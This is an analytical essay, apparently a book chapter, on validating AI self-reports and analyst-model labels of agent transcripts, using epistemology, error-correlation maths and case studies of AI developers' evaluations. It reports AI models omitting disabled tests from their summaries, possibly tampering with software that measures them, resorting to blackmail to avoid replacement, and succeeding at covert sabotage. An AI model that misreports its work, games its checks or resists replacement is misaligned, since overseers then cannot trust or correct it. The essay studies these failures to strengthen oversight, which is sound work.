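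In principle, a later instance with the same weights that receives exactly the same tokens, in their original roles, should compute almost the same activations as the first instance did. It might then have whatever limited access the first instance had to its intentions, as in the "bread" experiment. The activations would no longer match if the transcript were presented as a document, the chain of thought were missing or the model were a newer version. Restoring the original roles also recreates the conditions under which Khullar and colleagues found models rating their own work too leniently, so the later instance is likely to show the same bias.

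Rerunning the task is usually a better way to check a model's stated reason. Suppose an agent skipped a slow test and explained that the user had asked for a quick fix. A researcher can run the task 100 times with that request and 100 times without it. If the agent skips the test 60 times with the request and 10 times without, the explanation is plausible. If the counts are 60 and 58, the request probably made little difference. Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups of different people, but a researcher can give the same model both versions, and it will have no memory of the other. Part of Smith and Miller's objection remains, because reruns show what generally influences the model, not what made it skip the test in the original run. Reruns also require the model to be available, and OpenAI's internal model was not available in the Hugging Face investigation.

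Different statements call for different checks:

| What the model writes | How to check it | What it is worth unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I ran the tests." | Look for the tool call and its output | A pointer to where to look |
| "I skipped the test because you wanted a quick fix." | Rerun with and without the request | A hypothesis |
| "I would refuse that request." | Make the request many times | A prediction with an unknown error rate |
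| "I am careful with private data." | Examine conduct across many runs | Evidence of how training and the prompt shape self-description |
| "I didn't notice the warning." | See whether the software passed the warning to the model | Very little if the warning did reach the model |

In the first two cases, the tool call or the reruns provide the evidence, and the self-report saves time by suggesting what to look for. GPT-5.6 Sol's admission about its false claim in a research draft was useful in this way because a reader could open the script and confirm it. But an admission can also be false, since a model that tends to agree with the user may explain a mistake it never made if the question assumes it made one.

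False self-reports can still be useful data, because researchers can compare them with the tool outputs to learn what a model tends to leave out.

Researchers can use a self-report as evidence without checking it individually when they know how often reports of that kind are right. Suppose an agent reports running the tests in each of 1,000 runs. A researcher picks 100 of the runs at random, checks the tool calls and finds that 92 of the reports are true. The researcher can then use the other 900 reports, with an expected error rate of about 8%. Checking statements about motive in the same way takes far more work, because each statement requires a set of reruns. The 92% figure does not measure the accuracy of those statements, since a model that reliably reports which commands it ran may still be guessing about why it ran them.

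## Why agreement with itself is weak evidence

Checking tool calls and rerunning tasks takes a lot of work. It takes much less work to have the model classify the same transcripts again and count how often the two sets of labels match, and this requires no reference labels. But a high match rate is weak evidence that the labels are right, for a logical reason that philosophers have debated for decades and a statistical reason that a short calculation can show.

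### The petrol gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described the logical problem in 2000. Roxanne, a driver, believes whatever her petrol gauge shows. The gauge is in fact accurate, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it either accurate or inaccurate. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, lays out her reasoning in steps that amount to this:

1. On this occasion, the gauge reads "full".
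2. On this occasion, the tank is full.
3. So on this occasion, the reading matches the tank.
4. On many other occasions, the reading also matched the tank.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne gets step 1 by looking at the gauge and step 2 by trusting its reading. Step 3 follows from the first two, step 4 repeats the process, and step 5 generalises from the results. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. No single step looks like a mistake, yet she has supposedly established that the gauge is accurate without looking into the tank.

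In step 2, Roxanne's only information about the tank comes from the gauge, so in step 3 she is comparing the gauge with itself. A gauge stuck at "full" would get the same perfect record.

Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Because Roxanne's gauge is reliable, every step seems justified under the theory, including the absurd last one. Briesen defends reliabilism by judging the procedure as a whole. Bootstrapping gives both good and bad gauges a perfect record, so it often leads to false conclusions and is not itself a reliable process.

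This defence depends on how one describes the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* calls this the generality problem. The same act of seeing a tree counts as "perception", as "vision" or as something much narrower, and each may have a different error rate. Analyst models have the same problem. GPT-5 judged code accurately overall but often passed its own broken code, so the process is reliable if described as "GPT-5 judging code" but not if described as "GPT-5 judging its own broken code".

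Titelbaum's diagnosis, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, is that an investigation can't support a claim if it could never count against it. He calls Roxanne's investigation "no-lose" because she can predict before she starts that every reading will "match". In his own example, a king has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has any and with convincing inventions if he doesn't. Even if every story is true, the king has learned nothing, because he would have heard such stories in either case.

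A company could bootstrap an analyst model without noticing if it keeps last year's labels as an answer key and scores this year's model against them. Suppose the old labels sort 1,000 transcripts into "completed" and "not completed", and 100 of those labels are wrong. A new model that repeats every old label will score 100%, while one that makes no errors will score 90%.

### Trusting a source that nobody can check

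People have to trust some sources without an independent check. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines the case of the senses. If someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, a second person can look, or a camera can photograph the scene, but then somebody has to look at the photograph. Any record of how often the senses are right also takes its evidence from the senses. Alston called this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary circular reasoning because the conclusion, that the senses are reliable, isn't among the premises, although a person has to rely on it in practice to accept them.

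Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion. If sensory experience is enough to justify a belief when there is no reason for doubt, the premises are justified and can support the conclusion. However, the argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts the senses, since that person will doubt the premises too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston later admitted that if gazing into a crystal ball is reliable, its own record can show this too. The argument therefore doesn't help anyone tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones.

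In 2002, Stewart Cohen turned this into a dilemma about the principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. People who reject the principle can collect knowledge from a source and then use it to conclude that the source is reliable, which seems too easy. People who accept it in a strict form, where knowledge of reliability has to come first, can't begin to trust any source. They would first need to know that some of its reports are true, which would require another trusted source, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Van Cleve argues that the strict form leads to widespread scepticism.

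Many philosophers therefore reject the principle, and *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* lists Alston, Alvin Goldman and Ernest Sosa among them. In *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, Steup (2019) prefers a third option, in which knowledge from the senses and knowledge of their reliability depend on each other and neither comes first. He considers this kind of circle harmless.

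The usual reply to Cohen is that a reliable source can provide knowledge even though it can't certify its own reliability. This gives limited support to using an analyst model's labels. If the labels are accurate, readers may well learn something from them, even if nobody has yet shown that they are accurate.

A model has a weaker claim to be trusted without checking than the senses do. Alston's argument concerns basic sources, such as the senses, for which any good argument for reliability has to rely on the source itself. Neither a petrol gauge nor an analyst model is basic in this sense. A driver can check the gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank, and a researcher can check the model by running the original tests, searching the tool outputs or having people label a sample.

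### What a repeat can establish

Repeating a classification is a weak check on its accuracy. If two runs give conflicting answers, at least one is wrong. If they give the same answer, the system is consistent, but it may be repeating an error, just as a stuck fuel gauge gives the same wrong reading twice.

Disagreement between runs is strong evidence of error, but agreement is evidence only that the model labels these transcripts consistently. Whether the labels are right depends on whether the model is reliable for this kind of transcript, which matching runs can't show.

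Titelbaum notes that writers on bootstrapping ask for independent checks but rarely explain what makes a check independent. When judges' errors can be counted, statistics provides a workable answer, in which independence is a matter of degree.

### How much a second judgement adds

Suppose two judges sort transcripts into two categories, and each is wrong about a share *e* of them. The correlation of their errors, *r*, is 0 if an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, and 1 if they are wrong about exactly the same transcripts. Then:

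P(both wrong) = e² + r·e(1 − e)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. The probability that both are right is 1 − 2e + P(both wrong). These are the results when each judge has an error rate of 10%:

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Labels agree | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
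| 0 | 81.0% | 1.0% | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 83.7% | 3.7% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 86.4% | 6.4% | 92.8% | 6.9% |
| 0.9 | 89.1% | 9.1% | 98.2% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.0% |

A label from one judge has a 10% chance of being wrong. If an independent judge agrees with the label, that chance falls to 1.2%. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 6.9%. The correlated judges also agree more often, 92.8% of the time instead of 82%, so a reader who sees only the agreement rate will trust them more.

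The agreement rate also doesn't determine the error rate. If two judges have the same error rate *e* and their errors have correlation *r*, their agreement rate is 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − *r*), which many combinations of *e* and *r* can produce. Agreement of 92.8% could mean an error rate of 3.7% with no correlation, 10% with a correlation of 0.6, or 30% with a correlation of about 0.83.

Disagreements between two judges give a minimum for their average error rate but no useful maximum. With two categories, exactly one of two conflicting labels is wrong, so if the judges disagree on 7.2% of transcripts, their average error rate is at least 3.6%.

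Agreement is even less informative when the category is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain sabotage and an analyst model labels all 1,000 as free of sabotage in both runs. The two runs agree on every transcript and are right about 99% of them, but the conclusion that there was no sabotage is false.

Estimating *r* requires reference labels. Suppose people label 200 transcripts and, by their labels, each judge gets 20 wrong, including 13 that both get wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, they would share about 2. The correlation is (0.065 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.61, although a sample with so few errors gives only a rough estimate.

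### Shared mistakes among different models

Using another model as the second judge should lower the correlation, by an amount that depends on the models. Overall agreement is a poor measure of that correlation, because two models that each answer 95% of questions correctly must agree on at least 90% of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions and measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. With four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time.

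The researchers found that models' errors are correlated. The correlation is substantially higher among models that share a developer or base architecture, and among models that are individually accurate. The researchers think the link with accuracy suggests that models' errors are converging as the models improve. They got similar results when they measured overall agreement and agreement when at least one model is wrong.

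Some of this overlap may have little to do with how the models are related. The researchers acknowledge that some questions may be harder than others, and that some wrong answers are closer to the right one, so accurate models may tend to choose them. The cause hardly matters to someone reading logs, because two models that miss the same misleading entry will agree on the wrong label whether they learned the mistake from the same data or the transcript was difficult.

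Their main measure can't serve as the *r* in the formula. With only two labels, two judges who are both wrong always give the same answer, so the measure would be 100% for every pair of models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), whose title summarises its conclusion, uses a measure that also accounts for agreement on correct answers and the probabilities the models assign. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that this measure may be better when those probabilities are available.

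Models can also be related through training data, as when a developer trains a new model, the "student", on text that an older one wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that each judge it tested showed a clear bias towards its own student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for certain types of question, and it was hard to detect when the question was subjective. If a company uses its large model to grade a small one trained on the large model's output, the grades may therefore be inflated, especially on a question like "Was this reply helpful?" A second judge from the same family may confirm the inflated grades.

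Judges from different families can also share a blind spot. The five-family panel, for example, was still too lenient towards GPT-5's code, although that leniency doesn't directly measure how correlated the judges' errors were.

The higher correlation among accurate models complicates the advice to use the most capable model as the analyst. That may be right for the first judge, but the best second judge may be a less accurate model whose errors are different. If the two error rates differ, the formula becomes:

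P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + r·√(e₁(1 − e₁)·e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose the first judge is wrong about 100 of 1,000 transcripts. A sister model with the same error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first judge's, will share 64 of those errors, so their disagreements expose only 36. An unrelated model that is wrong twice as often, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first judge's, will share 32 and expose 68. When the first judge and the unrelated model agree, 4.2% of their labels are wrong, compared with 6.9% for the first judge and the sister model. Using the unrelated model takes more work, because someone has to resolve 236 disagreements instead of 72.

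### What repeated runs can find

Runs of a single model differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Their errors are still correlated, because the model is far more likely to mislabel some transcripts than others. If *p* is the probability that the model mislabels a particular transcript, and *e* is the average of *p* across transcripts, then the correlation between the errors of two runs is the variance of *p* divided by *e*(1 − *e*).

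Suppose a model labels 720 of 1,000 transcripts correctly every time. It labels each of another 225 wrongly in one run out of five, and the last 55 wrongly in every run. On average, a single run contains 100 errors and two runs agree on 928 transcripts. The error correlation is 0.6, as in the third row of the table.

Repeated runs reduce errors on the 225 unsteady transcripts. If the researcher runs the model five times and takes the majority label for each transcript, the expected number of errors falls from 100 to about 68. With more runs it approaches 55 but never goes lower, because the model labels 55 transcripts wrongly every time.

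Requiring all the runs to agree doesn't solve the problem either. Five runs will give the same label to about 849 transcripts, and 6.5% of those labels will be wrong, hardly better than the 6.9% for two runs. If the errors were independent, only about one unanimous label in 59,000 would be wrong. With twenty runs the share rises to 7.1%, because the stricter rule excludes more of the transcripts whose labels vary between runs but are mostly correct, and keeps all 55 that every run mislabels in the same way.

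The five runs will disagree about roughly 151 transcripts, all from the unsteady group, and it makes sense to have a person read those. But a team that sends only disagreements to human reviewers will miss all 55 stable mistakes.

A team can also raise the agreement rate by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable token every time, but this doesn't remove the stable mistakes. If the analyst model in this example returns only a one-token label, it will get the 225 unsteady transcripts right in every run. It will agree with itself 100% of the time, and 55 labels will still be wrong.

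Researchers learn more from repeating an analysis with something changed than from repeating it exactly. They can reword the question, reverse the order of the options or divide a long transcript at different points. If a mistake depends on one of these details, changing that detail may make the results disagree and expose the mistake. For example, if a judge prefers answers in a particular position, swapping the two answers reveals the preference, but repeating the comparison in the original order could miss it.

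No such change can restore evidence missing from the record. In the invented study of a coding agent, a judge with different blind spots might catch many of the rewritten tests. It would still miss the disabled tests that the agent's summaries left out, and its instructions would still include the company's definition of "completed".

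## Conflicts of interest

A company that decides what counts as "completed" for its own agent has a conflict of interest. Critics often use the term for any close connection between an evaluator and what it evaluates, which conflates several problems that may need different remedies.

The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) distinguishes self-interest threats from self-review threats. A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest could improperly influence an accountant's judgement. A self-review threat arises when an accountant has to rely on earlier work by the same person or firm and may not evaluate it properly. Someone who values a company's buildings and later audits accounts containing that valuation faces a self-review threat, even if the fee is the same whatever the audit finds.

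A judge can also be biased without having a stake in the result or earlier work to defend. An analyst model's bias towards long answers may be of this kind, like the error of a thermometer that reads two degrees too high.

| Problem | Example | What helps | What doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stake in the result | A company defines success for its own agent | Someone without the stake sets the definition, picks the sample and decides what to publish | Another analyst model with the same instructions |
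| Self-review threat | An engineer checks test software she wrote | A reviewer who took no part in the earlier work | Removing her bonus |
| Bias with no stake | An analyst model adopts the viewpoint of the agent it reads about | Measuring its errors against reference labels, then correcting them or changing the model | A neutral organisation that uses the same model |

### The research-automation index

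In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to Mint, the evidence was internal work records, including documents and Slack messages.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. For August, the index put 26% of the work at AL4, more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5. The AL4 share rose from under 1% in February, according to Mint, or from 1% in March, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic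 says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

The headline figure depends heavily on the line between AL3 and AL4, since at least 64% of the work was rated AL3. Suppose exactly 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4. If the raters mistook one in ten pieces of AL3 work for AL4 and made no other errors, the true share at AL4 would be about 19%. If they instead mistook one in ten pieces of AL4 work for AL3, it would be about 29%. "Close human direction" and "supervises" are close in meaning, so errors of that size seem quite possible.

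The low starting figure limits how much of February's work the raters could have wrongly put at AL4. If they had done so for even 5% of it, the index could not have been under 1%. This is useful only if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, and even then it is little evidence about August, when much more of the work was probably close to the AL4 threshold. An accurate rater could also be misled by the records, for example if an agent's status report credits the agent with a decision that a person made.

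To validate the index, people who know the work would have to rate a random sample of records without seeing Claude's labels. Anthropic would then have to publish how often the raters erred in each direction at the AL3–AL4 line. Soni and Ghaffary give no such error rate in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Employees know the work best, but they share the company's stake in the result. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor metrics like this one, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. That would address the conflict of interest, provided the evaluators rate some of the records themselves rather than check that Claude followed the instructions.

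Another option is to use a measure that needs less judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several metrics, including the capital share of AI research spending, which is roughly the share spent on things like computers rather than staff. An accountant could calculate this from the books without using a model, though it would not show who led a project.

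### Which error would serve Anthropic?

A high figure helps Anthropic advertise Claude to customers and investors. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026, possibly in the largest such offering ever. A high figure also supports the case for slowing the industry down, which chief executive Dario Amodei had made in an essay five days before the index appeared.

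A low figure helps Anthropic when it has to show that it has not crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on what safeguards more capable models require. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in November that the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She was commenting on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff.

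METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. KSL reports its view that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR's figure on the same kind of benchmark data was 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates are compatible.

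Employees' own estimates of their productivity were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

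In February, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Benchmarks could not easily rule this out, because the model had roughly reached the threshold scores Anthropic had set in advance, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey. None of the 16 participants thought the model could do the job, although some thought it might with sufficiently powerful supporting software. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

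These polls concerned different models and questions, so they don't prove that employees slanted their answers. But readers can't correct for the company's stake by simply lowering its figures, because the company sometimes benefits from a figure that is too high and sometimes from one that is too low.

When it is clear which result would flatter a company, the company can settle doubtful cases against itself. Anthropic did this when it reported that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research, and 12% of the computing power for research carried out by AI. Soni reports that Anthropic counted computing as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. For the automation index, it is less clear which result would be unflattering, so Anthropic could instead publish two figures, one with all borderline work classified as AL3 and one with all of it classified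 as AL4.

### Opus 4.6 and the software that tested it

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a self-review threat. Anthropic writes that it used the model extensively, under time pressure, to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems. It acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the software meant to measure its capabilities. Teams in a hurry may also accept code changes they don't fully understand.

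This arrangement can distort a score even if the model has no hidden goals. Suppose a model solves 140 of 200 tasks. Faulty test software marks 10 of its correct answers as failures and 10 of its wrong answers as passes, so the errors cancel and the reported score is still 140. The team then asks the model to explain the 60 tasks marked as failures. It finds the 10 false failures and repairs the software, but nobody asks about the passes. Every repair is correct, but the reported score rises to 150, which is 10 too high.

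A human engineer could make the same error, so this part of the problem is a bias that does not come from having a stake in the outcome. The remedy is to inspect a random sample of passes as well as failures. Addressing the self-review threat instead requires a person or an unrelated model to review each change, preferably without knowing how it affects the score. Rerunning the tests on a copy of the software that Opus 4.6 never touched would also show how much its changes affected the results.

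Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant for this model. Its reasons were that models trained under its standard practices are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason looks circular, because tampering by the model might be why the tests showed no evidence of misalignment.

The circularity is only partial, however. According to METR (2026), which reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, the finding also drew on studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of its use in pilot projects, and testing by outsiders. Corrupted test software would not obviously affect all of these. The system card also doesn't specify which tests the model helped to debug, and faults in a coding benchmark matter much less here than faults in a test for deception. The argument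 is weakest for the sabotage report's further claim that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals, because that claim is about its capabilities, which the software it helped to debug was designed to measure.

Anthropic has some internal separation of roles. One team writes the capability findings, another critiques them, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The critics have no earlier findings of their own to defend, but they still work for a company that wants to release the model. The self-review threat also remains to some extent, because the accountants' definition covers work by other people in the same firm.

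### Claude as the auditor of a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, with some external safety filters relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. The auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, invented situations and played the user. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations. Each model took part in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones, based on 250 starting prompts.

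Anthropic gains commercially if a competitor's models look unsafe, but not all of the main results favoured Anthropic. OpenAI's o3 often matched or outperformed Anthropic's best public models, and Claude Opus 4 was the model most prone to whistleblowing, by a modest margin. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially in their willingness to help users with harmful requests. The favourable findings about o3 deserve somewhat more weight because they go against Anthropic's interest. The findings about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may be just as accurate, but their credibility depends more on the quoted conversations.

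Bowman and colleagues hid the tested models' identities from the judge, except in rare cases when a model named itself. Experiments on self-preference suggest that hiding the name removes little of a judge's bias. Claude also wrote the situations, so Anthropic's models received prompts in a familiar style. That could have helped them or made it easier for the auditor to find their weak points.

The clearest bias came from the testing software rather than from a stake in the results. The researchers had built the software for Claude, and it passed tool calls as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts, which Bowman and colleagues say was almost certainly due to their software. In a test of covert sabotage, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, mostly because they worked better with the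 software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. Taken at face value, this result makes Claude look more dangerous. The same technical handicap can therefore make a rival's models look worse on one test and safer on another.

The choice of auditor affected the ranking too. When the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor, in a different set-up that encouraged many short attempts, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models. The report's summary also rates o4-mini, like o3, as at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models, but a later passage lists o4-mini among the models that did worse on many measures. These discrepancies support Bowman and colleagues' warning against precise numerical comparisons.

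OpenAI ran its own tests on Anthropic's models, so the two halves don't form a matched pair. If both companies' judges had scored the same conversations from both companies' models, a researcher could have estimated how much each judge favours its own side:

home bonus = ½ × [(Claude judge's score for Claude − its score for GPT) − (GPT judge's score for Claude − its score for GPT)]

Suppose the Claude judge gives Claude 8 out of 10 and GPT 6, while the GPT judge gives both of them 7. Claude's lead is 2 points with the first judge and 0 with the second, so the home bonus each judge gives its own side is 1 point. Without that bonus, both judges would score Claude 1 point higher than GPT. This calculation assumes that the two judges favour their own side equally and use the scale in the same way. It also can't remove the effect of an interest that the companies share, such as an interest in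 the public believing that leading models are safe.

### Does the model have a stake?

Like the people involved, a model might have a stake in a study's results, because those results can affect whether its developer deploys, retrains or withdraws it.

Training can give a model dispositions that work like interests in some situations, whether or not the model has feelings. In one well-known family of fictional scenarios, an AI assistant learns that its company plans to replace it, and it has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Bowman and colleagues report that in a modified version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. A model that sometimes acts to prevent its replacement in a story might also be too lenient when analysing a transcript that could lead to its retraining.

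But the scenarios were designed to elicit this behaviour, and a request to label 1,000 transcripts is very different. Bowman and colleagues' broader search for self-preservation found little of concern beyond the blackmail. However, the auditor and judge often lost track of these complicated situations, so the researchers gave no scores. An instance that labels a transcript also won't be around to benefit from a lenient grade, and no experiment described so far has shown a model grading leniently *in order to* protect itself.

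In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, stating outright that the work was the model's own affected its ratings far less than placing the work in the model's earlier turn. A judge protecting its interests would be expected to give higher ratings when told the work was its own, so the result looks more like a habit of continuing consistently from what came before, which is a simpler explanation than self-interest. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers may have trained models to look impartial when someone mentions authorship.

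A researcher could test more directly whether the analyst's stake in the results affects its labels by giving it the same transcripts under four descriptions. The researcher tells the analyst that the transcripts come either from its own model or from another developer's, and that the results will either decide whether that model is withdrawn or have no consequences. If the analyst finds about 120 failures in each of three conditions but only 90 when its own model faces withdrawal, its labels depend on the consequences for itself. If it finds 90 whenever either model faces withdrawal, the better explanation is general leniency under high stakes.

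Researchers can take precautions without first settling whether an AI system has a conflicting interest. Under the accountants' code, auditors consider whether the circumstances create a threat, and they don't have to prove that anyone has a bad motive. Leaving the consequences of the findings out of the analyst's prompt takes no extra work, and having an unrelated model label a sample takes little.

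### How large the effect is when people have the stake

Medicine has the most evidence on how a sponsor's stake affects published results. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies comparing industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on effectiveness (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), so if 50 of 100 other studies reported such results, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

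Companies may sponsor trials of better products, since they know a great deal about a drug before they pay for a large trial and have little reason to fund one they expect to fail. The review can't rule this out. But the conclusions of its sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies, which a better drug would not explain. The sponsored studies did not do worse on standard checks of trial quality, and did better on blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. The bias could therefore come from choices that those checks don't cover, such as which rival drug to test against and at what dose.

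Trials that compare two companies' drugs directly are a better test of the objection. Heres and colleagues (2006) found that, in such trials of newer antipsychotics, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the sponsored trials. Trials comparing the same two drugs, such as olanzapine and risperidone, favoured different ones when different companies paid, so product quality can't explain the whole pattern.

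Education research shows a similar gap. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, used studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database that screens research for quality. Evaluations that a programme's developer had carried out or commissioned found average gains of around 0.3 standard deviations, compared with somewhat under 0.2 in independent ones. A gain of 0.3 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The paper also presents evidence that the developers' programmes were not simply more effective. If developers leave disappointing evaluations unpublished, a gap like this can appear even when every published study is honest.

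These ratios do not transfer to Anthropic's 26%, because they are averages over many studies with an independent comparison group, and the index is one company's measurement. But the way a stake influences findings still applies. In both fields, the screened studies met ordinary quality standards, and the sponsor could still influence which questions were studied and which results appeared. An AI developer makes the same kinds of choices before its analyst model reads the first transcript.

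### What disclosure can repair

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every AI evaluation come with a structured card stating who the auditors are, the evaluation's scope and methods, the auditors' access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the evaluation reports they examined left out important parts of this information, including conflicts of interest.

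Such a card would show readers where to look. Without the passage in the Opus 4.6 system card, nobody outside Anthropic could have asked whether the model affected its own scores. In its assessment, METR includes a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. According to ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish also called them commercially sensitive. It helps readers to know that METR's conclusions rest largely on material they can't see, but they still can't check that material.

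Disclosure also doesn't correct the measurement. A reader who learns that Claude rated the automation index still doesn't know whether the reported 26% should be 19% or 29%. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they gave even higher estimates, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase.

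Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, praised Anthropic for publishing the Opus 4.6 details but added that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". A card is more useful if it reports how large a problem is as well as that it exists. For the automation index, that would mean reporting the raters' error rates in each direction. For Opus 4.6, it would mean reporting the scores before and after the model's changes to the software, with a list of the changes that someone else had reviewed.

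## What the sociology of science learned from studying itself

Human researchers had to study themselves long before AI developers had models do it. From around 1970, a group of mostly British sociologists tried to explain how scientists come to accept their theories, citing factors such as training, institutions and politics. The same kind of explanation could be applied to the sociologists' own theories, and they spent much of the next two decades arguing about what followed from that.

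### Bloor's four requirements

David Bloor of the University of Edinburgh set out the field's best-known principles in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). He called his approach the strong programme and required it to be:

- **causal**, looking for the conditions, social and otherwise, that bring about beliefs;
- **impartial**, explaining true beliefs as well as false ones, and successes as well as failures;
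- **symmetrical**, using the same types of cause for both;
- **reflexive**, so that its explanations apply in principle to sociology itself.

Impartiality requires explaining beliefs that succeeded as well as those that failed, and symmetry requires explaining both with the same kinds of cause. A historian who attributes a failed theory to politics and a successful one to the evidence meets the first requirement but not the second.

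Bloor opposed the idea that only mistakes have causes. In the book's first chapter, which later appeared in Russian as *Сильная программа в социологии знания* (Bloor, 2002), he compares that idea to looking for the cause of a derailment without ever asking what keeps trains on the rails. He models his own approach on physiology, which explains both health and disease, and mechanics, which explains both why bridges stand and why they collapse.

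One of Bloor's examples is the physicist Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the 1860s that the Sun could not have burned long enough for evolution to take place. By the end of the century, geologists were willing to say that Kelvin had probably made a mistake, although nobody had yet discovered the nuclear source of the Sun's energy. Bloor attributes their confidence to the growth of geology as a discipline, with its accumulating observations of fossils. Although the geologists were right, their belief had a partly social cause.

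Reflexivity follows from the programme's generality. If social causes help to explain all scientific beliefs except those of sociologists, then sociologists are a counterexample to their own theory. Bloor applied the requirement to himself in an interview with Briatte (2007), where he traced the Edinburgh group's interest in causes to David Edge, who made the appointments. Edge had trained as a radio astronomer, and Bloor thought Edge had probably picked people who shared his outlook.

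The practical lesson for log analysis comes from the symmetry requirement. Engineers who investigate only the tests their model failed treat success as needing no explanation. The invented example of the faulty test software showed how this can inflate a score even when every repair is correct.

### The "you too" objection

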